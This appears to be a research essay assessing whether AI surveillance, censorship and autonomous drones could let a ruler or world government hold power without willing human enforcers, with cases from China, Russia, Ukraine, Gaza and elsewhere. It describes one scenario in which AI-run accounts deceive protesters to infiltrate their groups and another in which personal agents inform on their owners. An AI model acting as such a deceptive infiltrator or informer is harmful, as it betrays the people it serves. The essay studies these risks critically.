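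Anti-corruption software could give a ruler power over disloyal officials. If most officials have broken some rule, a ruler with evidence against all of them can choose which ones to prosecute. The software would not necessarily detect disloyalty, however, because a general can plan a coup without taking a bribe. Other tools are used to monitor enforcers more directly. Chen reported that a system in Guizhou province showed every police officer's live location.

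### Russia and Belarus

Police in Moscow have used Sfera, a facial recognition system in the city's metro, against protesters. The city introduced Sfera as part of an effort to make paying fares easier, and connected it to passport records and other government data. By 2022, police had detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies*. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them before large holidays, when no protest had begun.

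These arrests come close to what Bostrom meant by keeping challenges from emerging. But the police were working from a list of people who had already protested, which would not include an organiser who had never attended a demonstration. The Russian authorities have published little about how often Sfera identifies the wrong person.

The rest of the country is less advanced. The Insider reports that in May 2026 only about a million of Russia's 15 million cameras, roughly 7%, were connected to AI. The FSB, the main domestic security service, also ordered a system called Spider that was supposed to read the news, identify opposition figures and forecast protests. The project stopped because the contractor could not build a stable version that worked with language models. Duty officers still write the daily summaries with older tools.

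Belarus has used the same kind of technology mainly to punish people after they have protested. Its monitoring system connects more than 13,000 cameras to the databases of its security service, the KGB. Officers also used software to analyze photographs and video of the mass protests of 2020 and 2021, including images of some people who had partly covered their faces. Police searched, detained and imprisoned people years after they had marched.

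A large crowd used to offer some protection, because the police could arrest only a few of the people in it. Software that can identify the rest afterwards from recordings removes much of that protection. But the recordings are a threat only if the government survives to use them, so being on camera matters much less once people expect the government to fall within days. Archives like Belarus's are therefore more useful for preventing the first small protests than for stopping a revolution already under way.

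The arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, set off protests in Turkey in 2025. Security services compared street footage with social media profiles to help identify and detain about 2,000 protesters and independent journalists. Turkish lawyers have since warned that a planned system for profiling suspected terrorists could lead to mass accusations without real evidence.

### The United States

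American surveillance is more fragmented, and private companies own much of it. Flock Safety, which makes cameras that read licence plates, operates in more than 6,000 cities. Its customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, and each customer owns the data its cameras collect. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes how informal sharing lets federal agencies obtain data that state laws or their own contracts would keep from them. Police who search the system must record a reason, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to tell whether the search was proper.

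The cameras also check plates against national police databases, which are often out of date or wrong. A database error can lead officers to stop an innocent driver even if the camera has read the plate correctly.

Federal agencies can also legally buy bulk datasets that could reveal who owns an anonymous social media account, according to *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026). For example, the owner may have linked the account to a home address by using it to log in to a delivery service. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, has bought location data that brokers collect from phone apps. In April 2025, it gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for a system to help select people for deportation and track their cases.

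Ball then imagines how the government could combine such tools against people protesting ICE. The FBI would run hundreds of AI-controlled accounts that spent months posting as local residents, gained people's trust and joined protesters' private planning groups. Software would match the groups' members to their real names and purchases, and police would arrive equipped with facial recognition and ready to make mass arrests. Ball argues that the technology for this scenario already exists and that only policy and budgets prevent it.

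Each part exists, but that doesn't show that the whole system would work. The AI accounts would have to deceive people who may know one another in person, and the software would have to match names correctly and very quickly. Ball is more convincing about the shortage of analysts. When Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how much data the National Security Agency was collecting, the agency had far more than it could examine. It could offer little evidence of success beyond uncovering a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Language models could read much of the data that analysts had no time to read.

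In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that ICE had grown from about 10,000 officers and agents to about 22,000. The agency has not used technology to reduce its workforce. Better software can produce more names and addresses, but officers still have to go to each address.

### How many people the systems still need

Xinjiang shows how much human work an AI surveillance system can create. Since 2014, the authorities there have sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people at home. If all of them had served at once, they would have numbered one for every 65 Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, close to the Stasi's ratio in East Germany. That figure leaves out the regular police, so even with its cameras and databases, Xinjiang probably used at least as many people, relative to the population being watched, as East Germany did.

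A world government would face the same problem on a larger scale. The four prefectures in the 2017 bulletin have about 10 million inhabitants, so the platform flagged roughly 0.24% of them in a week. At that rate, a world of 8 billion people would produce about 20 million flags a week. If two officials spent half a day on each, the checks would require about four million officials, which a world government could probably employ. But if it detained 67% of the people flagged, as officials in southern Xinjiang did, it would take about 13 million new prisoners every week. No government could keep that up for long, so a world government would have to use the system much more selectively or reserve it for short campaigns.

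Some enforcement already happens without officers. Iran's dress-code cameras feed a system that can fine a woman, block her bank account and send her a court summons, according to The Insider. In China's Anhui province, introducing AI also reportedly cut the time prosecutors spent reviewing cases such as theft and traffic accidents by 50–70%.

Censorship is probably where AI has replaced the most human work. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built tools that scan text, images and video, delete banned material within seconds and send uncertain cases to human reviewers. TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for training a language model to do this work. An expert on Chinese censorship expected this to make censorship much more efficient.

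The evidence on how many censors remain is mixed. The Insider reports that companies no longer need large numbers of moderators, and keep people mainly to train the software and decide the hardest political cases. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still depend on people to understand satire, follow changes in what is politically sensitive, and read Uyghur and Tibetan. They expect this dependence to shrink. The advertisements show that companies are still hiring, but not how many more people they would have needed without AI.

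The Chinese government is paying for models that can analyse opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial developers have little reason to build them for such small markets.

Chinese police have also begun to use language models for analysis. Hangzhou added DeepSeek to its City Brain in February 2025, and many police bureaus have announced similar projects. A bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, said its system could analyse a suspect's movements and vehicle to help decide where to send officers. These announcements may be exaggerated, and a bureau that installs a model may still employ its analysts. Ryan and colleagues describe these uses as still at a fairly early stage.

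Software has therefore taken over much of the reading and is starting to take over analysis, but people still make nearly all the home visits and arrests, as one would expect from Lian's argument.

### Protest, exposure and activists' own AI

PRIO's researchers argue that China is the strongest test of digital control and that the result is ambiguous. The China Dissent Monitor, which tracks protests, has recorded more and more of them even as surveillance has grown. Many concern unpaid wages, land seizures or pollution, and censoring complaints does not solve these problems. Deleting a post can even draw attention to it. The researchers accept that there might have been more protests without surveillance. A rising number of wage disputes also does not mean that the government is in danger.

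The spread of digital surveillance is a particular concern in countries that are only beginning to become authoritarian. China built its digital system on top of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations that had watched people for decades. Other governments can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package, without building such a network first. This could make it easier for a world government to extend its control to places where it had little presence. However, if the human network accounts for much of China's control, a government that bought only the equipment would get a weaker system.

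In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) find that digital repression has increased around the world. The average country's score on their index rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, with increases in Italy and the United States as well as in China and Russia. They attribute much of the increase to AI, because falling prices let poorer states use it to sort through messages, bank records and drone footage. But the index also covers internet shutdowns and disinformation, and comparing two averages cannot show how much of the change AI caused.

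Feldstein and Joshi also see reasons for hope. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and found ways around state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful leader. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to spread anger about nepotism, and forced their leaders from office. But none of these governments had anything like China's control of the internet, and Hungary still held elections that the opposition could win.

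AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a user's behalf, may give activists more help. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, describes the foundation's training programme in *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). The foundation changed its approach after January 2026, when OpenClaw, free software for running a personal agent, became popular. Gladstein writes that activists can now plan, research and build complex products in minutes or hours for $10 or $100, when this used to take weeks or months and cost $10,000 or more.

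Gladstein is describing the foundation's own programme, and cheaper work does not necessarily bring political success. The foundation also paid for ASPI's report on Chinese repression, so it has supported research on both sides of the question. For people under a dictatorship, the most important development may be chatbots that run entirely on an iPhone, which was possible by May 2026. No company or government could read the user's questions on a server or cut off the service.

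A personal agent could also endanger its owner. An activist's agent needs access to their plans and contacts to be useful, and police who seized the phone could learn them too. Xinjiang's police already search phones at checkpoints. Seth Lazar, a philosopher whom Ball interviewed, warns that language models could easily act as informers.

### What would remain under a technological monopoly

Many of these limits depend on places outside the ruler's control. The Aksu list became public because someone in Xinjiang sent it to Radio Free Asia, which passed it to Human Rights Watch. The Human Rights Foundation can train dissidents because it works from countries they can travel to or contact. Under a singleton, a leaker could still show documents to neighbours, but there would be no foreign broadcaster to publish them and no foreign court or government to act on them.

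A ruler with a technological monopoly would also control the chip factories, so it would not depend on foreign suppliers. Russia and North Korea now get advanced chips through smugglers at extra cost, which slows their surveillance projects.

Activists might keep some AI, because a ruler could monopolize decisive technologies without controlling every chatbot. Models that people had already downloaded would keep working as long as their phones did. But the ruler could require new devices to block unapproved software, and the old models would fall further behind the state's own. Activists with AI from 2026 might still write leaflets and translate documents quickly, but would have little chance of hiding from a system many years more advanced.

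Amsterdam tested a system for detecting welfare fraud, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens, and abandoned it after a series of audits. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six systems, and this is the only one that officials formally dismantled. Under a singleton, elections and independent audits could survive only if the singleton kept them. A democratic world government might keep them, but a ruler who wanted to be permanent would have strong reason to abolish such audits.

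A ruler with a monopoly on technology would still face grievances. The ruler might be rich enough to pay every unpaid wage, but people would resent losing their religion, their language or a relative in a camp. Whether they could act on that resentment would depend largely on the people who carry out the ruler's orders.

The people who run a surveillance system are the check on a ruler most likely to survive, at least at first, after one power gains a world monopoly. In Xinjiang, exhausted officials did not do their checks properly, and better chips would not have changed that. Chinese bureaucrats obstructed Zero Trust, an AI anti-corruption system, without foreign help. A ruler could reduce such neglect and obstruction with body cameras, surprise inspections and AI that compared each official's reports with other data, but could not eliminate them as long as people did the work.

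## Autonomous weapons in use today

Surveillance systems still depend on people to make arrests. Armed drones and robots are the most likely to change that, and armies now use them in enormous numbers. Most of the evidence about these weapons comes from wars, where they are used to destroy enemy soldiers and equipment, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would work for governing a population.

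### Degrees of autonomy

Journalists and manufacturers call many different weapons autonomous. For a ruler, the important difference is who picks the target, because that person can refuse.

| Degree of autonomy | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Picks the target and steers the weapon all the way | Ordinary attack drones in Ukraine |
| Machine guidance in the last stretch | Picks the target, then lets go of the controls | Ukraine's Lupynis drone |
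| Human approval | Accepts or rejects targets that software proposes | Israel's Lavender system, by some officers' accounts |
| No human decision | Launches the weapon | The Kargu-2 drone in Libya, on one reading of a UN report |

Only weapons in the bottom row are autonomous in the strict sense. A drone that navigates hundreds of kilometres without help does not qualify if a person chose its target, such as a refinery, in advance.

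Autonomous weapons can be as simple as landmines, according to a comment in Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Once laid, a minefield can close a border without anyone's further consent, but it kills whoever walks into it. A ruler who wants to kill only rebels needs a machine that can tell them apart from everyone else.

### The drone war in Ukraine

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, a November report from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, puts the year's output of FPV drones at 8–9 million. It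 says Russian troops used to attack in groups of 30 to 50 but changed their tactics because there were so many drones. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the army were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025.

Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry says that crews recorded every strike on video and that a government technology agency verified it. This is unusually good documentation for a war, but it is still one side's count. At that rate, Ukraine makes about 27 drones for every Russian casualty. Drones that don't cause casualties hit vehicles or buildings, fly scouting missions, miss, or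 never reach the front.

Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Their share of casualties appears to be lower. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian losses in November at 68,104 killed and wounded (UNITED24 Media, *Russia’s Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November*). The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's drone branch, reported hitting more than 20,000 soldiers that month, or about 29% of the total (Militarnyi, 2026, *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026*). Ordinary brigades also fly drones, however, and if all Ukrainian drones hit about 34,000 people in November, as they did in March, their share would be half. The strike and casualty figures could both be right, because a strike on an empty truck causes no casualties. The General Staff may also have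 overestimated total Russian losses.

An ordinary FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot, which an enemy can jam. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team from late 2024 to early 2025, came away disillusioned, partly because of jamming. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem, because software can steer the drone to its target after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine added AI guidance to FPV drones on a large scale in 2025, and in 2026 to larger drones that can hit supply convoys about 150 miles behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American think tank, traces Ukraine and Russia's work on machine vision back to at least mid-2023, so the technology took about two years to spread.

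Longer-range drones also need to find their way when jammers block satellite navigation. According to the defence ministry's account in Euromaidan Press (2026), cameras capture roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software compares these with stored satellite images. The drone then switches from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach.

In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watched a test of the Lupynis, a drone whose software can take over for the last 500 metres. A pilot flew the drone over a field, selected an old car moving along a dirt road, and let go of the control stick once the software had locked on. The drone then flew itself to the car. It carried no explosive, nobody tried to jam it, and the manufacturer had chosen the place and the target. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that AI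 could make a user "10,000 times more effective", but the demonstration did not test that claim. Dozens of military units fly the drone, which is better evidence that it is useful.

A member of the test team said the drone recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects. This is useful near the front, where almost any armoured vehicle on the Russian side is a legitimate target, but it would not help pick out a rebel in a city under a dictatorship, where nearly everybody is a bystander and rebels look like everyone else.

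Weather still limits drones. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the number of soldiers hit by the Unmanned Systems Forces fell from 688 to 437 in a day when Russian troops attacked in fog on 13 November. It is unclear from two days' figures how much of the 36% drop the fog caused, but drones that steer by camera need to see. Some users have also found the AI unreliable. A pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech", and expected more drones to use fibre-optic cables instead. These drones have no radio link to jam, but a person still has to fly them.

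There are also reports of weapons in Ukraine attacking without a human decision, but none is well documented. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar reportedly cut their communications in about mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine has no weapons in service that pick and attack targets without a person. A drone with no link to its operator may leave no video or log, so outsiders would find it very hard to prove such an attack.

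Russia may be close to the same point. On 2 December 2026 it attacked Kyiv with drones that had autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) writes in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not show that the drones over Kyiv did so. An AI programmer in Ukraine's National Guard gave a more modest description in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, calling the current state "task-level autonomy", in which software does separate jobs such as tracking and the final approach.

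Rebels with a jammer may be able to stop a drone that needs a radio link. Drones that work without a link are harder for rebels to stop, but they are also harder for the ruler to stop, because the ruler may not be able to order them to turn back.

### Libya in 2020

The most famous case of a machine that may have attacked people on its own comes from Libya, and it is also one of the least certain. On 27 March 2020 the country's UN-recognised government announced an offensive against the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. The UN panel's final report, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), says that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys, and that these systems were programmed so that they could attack without a data connection to an operator. The passage is reproduced in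 the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page in the Red Cross's legal casebook.

Investigators found the remains of a Kargu-2 in Libya. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the attack killed anyone, although the panel implies that it did. The panel's account also lists several kinds of weapon together without identifying which one hit which convoy.

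A drone that attacks without a data connection may still be attacking a target that a person chose. The Lupynis needs no connection in its last 500 metres, but a pilot selects its target beforehand. The chief executive of STM, the Kargu-2's Turkish manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia in 2021 that the drone could not select a target and attack unless an operator pushed the button. A company accused of selling killer robots has an obvious reason to deny it, but the panel published no evidence that settles the question.

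### Choosing targets in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system is closer to what a police state would need, because it assessed individuals. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said Lavender used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects, though the number depended on the score the army chose as its threshold. A second program sent an alert when a marked man entered his home, where the air force could then bomb him.

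According to the officers, the army approved Lavender's lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding that about 90% had some link to Hamas or another armed group. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it had no such link. The check could not measure how many militants the system missed. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

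The Israeli military disputed this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the rules. A person makes the final decision in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether that person did any real checking. Outsiders have no access to the records that could settle the question.

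One person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. Human approval can therefore be a very weak restraint on a ruler, who needs only a few willing people to provide it. But other people still had to prepare the aircraft, fly them and drop the bombs, and any of them could have refused.

Israel used software to produce targets faster, but it still needed a large army. It called up about 300,000 reservists after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and fought on the ground for two years in a territory of about 365 square kilometres. Within days of the ceasefire of October 2025, armed Hamas men were policing streets again. Hamas had weapons, tunnels and years to prepare, so an unarmed population would be easier to control. Even so, the war in Gaza suggests that a long list of targets and the means to hit them are not enough to control a territory.

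### Drones against protesters and rebels

Governments have mostly used drones to watch or frighten crowds. During Shanghai's lockdown in 2022, drones with loudspeakers told residents not to open their windows and sing. UN investigators reported in 2025 that Iran had used drones to look for women breaking its dress code. The drones could not force anyone to comply in either case, so the threat was that police would come later.

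Israel has gone further in using weapons meant to injure or disperse people. In 2018 it dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border. Soldiers were still deployed there, and they killed about 60 people with live fire on a single day that May. The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that Israel had installed robotic guns above a refugee camp and in the city of Hebron, both in the occupied West Bank. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and use AI to track targets, but soldiers operate them. Soldiers working from a screen are not exposed to thrown stones and cannot hear the people below, which may make an order to fire easier to obey.

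In 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. They needed the robot because they could not approach him safely, and they had no doubt about who he was.

Haiti's government has tried to use drones as a substitute for police. Gangs controlled most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and a government task force began attacking them with explosive drones in March 2025. In September a strike aimed at a gang leader killed eight children, the Associated Press reported. UN officials estimated that year that gangs still held about 90% of the city. The strikes killed gang members in places where officers could not go, but the government had too few officers to take over those places afterwards.

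Drones were more useful to Ethiopia's government, which faced a rebel army in the open. In late 2021, fighters from the Tigray region advanced to within about 200 kilometres of the capital. The government hit them and their supply lines with foreign-made armed drones, and they retreated in December. The government had also recruited many soldiers, so drones were only part of the reason for the retreat. Another rebellion began in the Amhara region in 2023, and the rebels there have held large parts of the countryside despite further drone strikes.

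People chose the targets in all of these cases. The cases suggest that remote-controlled drones help a government most when its enemies gather in large groups or travel in convoys. The marchers in Leipzig in 1989 would have been very vulnerable to such drones, but a few officers plotting in private would not give them a target of this kind.

### Destroying a target and holding a city

Guarding a closed area is the easiest job to give to a machine, because the machine can treat anyone who enters as an enemy. Destroying a vehicle is harder, but the new guided drones do it well. Making an arrest is harder still, because it requires finding the right person among others, restraining them without killing them, and taking them somewhere.

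In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only flying drones and ground robots. One robot blew up at the entrance to a dugout, and when a second approached, the soldiers inside held up a sign saying they wanted to surrender. Drones then led them to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade's account fits the video it released, but the capture depended on the soldiers walking into captivity by themselves to avoid being killed. A police robot could sometimes make a frightened suspect surrender in the same way. It would have more trouble with someone who sat down in the street, since it could only leave them there or kill them.

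Drones can frighten people into staying off the streets. Russian drone crews have hunted individual people in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson, a practice residents call a "human safari". A UN commission of inquiry found in May 2025 that these attacks had killed almost 150 civilians. The Institute for the Study of War lists the practice among the tactics that helped Russian troops advance elsewhere by cutting off Ukrainian positions, though Ukraine kept control of Kherson itself. A ruler who did this to a city already under government control could probably keep people indoors, but the city's work would stop. That would matter much less to a ruler whose economy ran on machines.

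Ukraine has also used robots to take ground. Washington Technology's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) credits a combination of flying drones, ground robots and autonomous software with recapturing territory in the spring and summer while putting fewer soldiers at risk. An expert quoted in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defence institute RUSI, gives drones only part of the credit and thinks Ukraine gained much more from using them together with infantry and artillery. Of the three, only infantry can search buildings and guard a position for a month.

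Producing enough drones to patrol the world would be fairly easy, although they would be unable to open doors. Keeping one drone in the air for every thousand people would mean having 8 million in flight at a time. If each drone could fly for 30 minutes before spending 90 minutes charging, this would take 32 million drones, a little over three years of Ukraine's present output. At $2,000 each, slightly more than a Ukrainian charity says it pays for drones that shoot down other drones, they would cost $64 billion. Patrol drones would need charging stations and better sensors, so the true price would be higher, but a world government could afford it.

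### The people behind the machines

Machines have taken over parts of the work in Ukraine's drone army, but it still needs people at every stage, unlike the drone army Amodei fears, which would need almost nobody.

| Work | What machines did by late 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Made chips and many other parts | Assembled and tested drones, often by hand |
| Supply | Carried loads over the last, most dangerous stretch | Loaded and steered the robots, and moved goods to them |
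| Repair | Very little | Fixed robots, replaced batteries, updated software |
| Targeting | Spotted and followed vehicles, steered the final approach | Chose or approved nearly all targets |
| Command | Gathered video and reports in shared software | Decided where to fight and what to attack |

Military supply changed fastest. Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Francis Farrell, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). Russian drones had made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, and almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot unit. Most missions are simple deliveries, but the robots also evacuate wounded soldiers, lay mines and attack. Units earn points for successful missions, which they exchange for equipment, so they have a reason to log as many as possible.

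Ground drones keep their drivers away from danger but still need people to drive them. For *In the Ukraine war, new ground-based drones are playing a key role*, Kakissis (2026) visited a ground-drone unit working from a hut in eastern Ukraine. This arrangement helps an army short of soldiers because drivers are far safer in a hut than in a truck that could be hit. But a ruler worried about disobedience would still depend on drivers who could refuse orders.

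An FPV drone flies only once, so an army that relies on them has less need for mechanics than one that relies on tanks, and more need for factories to build replacements. It also needs engineers to keep adapting the drones, since each side keeps changing its jammers and the other has to respond. The company that makes the Lupynis, for example, tests its drones every day. A permanent world power would have no rival army to keep up with, so it could use the same software for longer.

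Automation has increased how much one person can do more in targeting than in piloting or command. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 with 117 drones hidden in trucks, Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. A pilot needs less skill if the drone steers itself on the final approach, but still flies only one at a time. With software that proposes targets for approval, one person can review more than a thousand in a working day, if 20 seconds is enough for each. Command has changed least, although Zelensky has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

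If drone pilots refused to work, a ruler's drones would stop that day, but if factory workers refused, the army could go on until its stocks ran out. Ukraine builds about 27,000 drones a day, and an army using them at that rate would exhaust a stock of a million in about five weeks. A ruler who used a thousand a day against unarmed people could make the same stock last nearly three years, long enough to train new workers or starve out the old ones. Factory workers would therefore have much less power over a ruler who had already won than over one still fighting a war.

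Assembling the drones would also take few workers. If each drone took three hours to assemble and test, making 10 million a year would employ about 17,000 people, not counting those who make the parts. That is far fewer people than in a large police force, and they would be easier to pay well. But it is also far more than the handful of engineers who might be left after full automation, and some of the workers would know how to sabotage the drones.

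### Drones in rebel hands

Many rebels have used the same cheap drones. When Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, they used home-built drones to hit army positions and commanders. The drones were probably not decisive, because many of Assad's soldiers had little wish to fight and his foreign allies were busy elsewhere. In Colombia, a drone attack on a police helicopter killed 13 officers in August 2025.

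Myanmar's civil war shows how rebels can lose an early advantage in drones. After the 2021 coup, resistance groups fitted commercial drones with explosives and used them against an army that had few ways to stop them. Drones helped a rebel alliance capture many army posts and several towns in an offensive that began in October 2023. The army then acquired large numbers of drones and jammers, and by 2025 it was retaking ground. Once a state recognizes that it needs a cheap weapon, it can usually buy more of it than its opponents can.

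Drones could be more dangerous to a ruler than to the ruler's army. In 2018, two drones exploded near a parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was giving a speech, but he was unhurt. Assassins used to have to get close and rarely escaped, but a drone's pilot can be a kilometre away. Rulers can respond by staying indoors and surrounding themselves with defences.

Ukraine's attack on the Russian air bases casts more doubt on whether surveillance can prevent surprise attacks. Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins on trucks and parked the trucks near the bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from the border. Preparations took about 18 months, in a country with millions of cameras and a powerful security service. But the agents had the support of a foreign state with its own factories and intelligence service, which no rebel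 under a singleton would have.

Whether a technological monopoly would keep drones from rebels depends on what it covers. Export controls have not kept foreign parts out of Russian weapons. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in one of Russia's new long-range drones. A world government that controlled every factory could close the routes used to smuggle such parts.

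The regime would then have to deal with the electronics people already owned. Azhnyuk told NPR that the software in the Lupynis is very different from the AI that runs in data centres, and all of it fits on a small computer inside the drone. So a monopoly on the most advanced chips would not be enough. The regime would also have to control ordinary processors, cameras, motors and batteries, which are in phones, toys, cars and power tools worldwide. Officials could restrict explosives more tightly than electronics. Old parts would gradually wear out, so rebels would find drones hardest to build several decades into the regime, if it lasted that long.

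Rebels with salvaged drones would also face a state with millions of new ones. They could ambush a patrol or kill an official, but would struggle to defend a town. Officers in the ruler's own drone force would not be outmatched in this way. They would already have working weapons, explosives and the access codes, so export controls would not hold them back.

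## What laws, contracts and company rules now allow

Officers who used a government's drones against its own citizens would break ordinary laws against murder and mutiny, but few rules deal specifically with such weapons. No treaty bans weapons that choose their own targets. The main American rule on them is a Defense Department policy, which the department can change itself.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

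The 2023 version of that policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander who decides when and where to release a swarm may already have exercised enough judgement.

A Defense Department directive requires most autonomous weapons to get approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces can use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The president can replace all of these officials, so the directive does more to prevent careless engineering than to restrain a president. It also applies only to the Defense Department, not to police forces or immigration agents.

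Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Midway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference did not open negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

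Supporters of a treaty could write one without the countries that object, as others did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and five European countries near Russia have recently left it because they want the mines for defence.

Even a strong new protocol to the 1980 convention would do little to protect people from their own government. The convention can apply to civil wars, but it expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A state could therefore comply with the protocol and still use autonomous drones against demonstrators. Human rights law already forbids states to kill peaceful demonstrators, but governments that shoot protesters ignore it.

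### Rules on surveillance

The European Union has restricted surveillance more than weapons. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned social scoring, the mass scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and the use of profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bans software that infers political opinions from biometric data such as faces. That ban alone would not cover software that infers opinions from what people write, which is the more promising way for a ruler to identify secret opponents.

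The act's best-known ban is on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places. Police may still use it to look for victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They need permission from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The rules are looser for searching recordings afterwards, even though Belarus used such searches to track down people who had marched months or years earlier.

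In a larger exception, the act does not apply at all to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could try to move its cameras into that category by calling its opponents a threat to national security. Hungary has also tested the limits of the policing rules. In March 2025 its parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march, and campaigners argued that this broke the act.

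American law restricts some ways of collecting data much more than others. In 2015 Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. But agencies believe they can buy similar data from brokers without a warrant. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it.

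This gap in the law matters more than it did when Congress left it open, because language models can now read such data in bulk. The gap was a main issue in the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused to allow

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Their contracts allowed some uses that Anthropic forbids its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see what the defence department did with the model.

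In autumn 2025 the department, which the government now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

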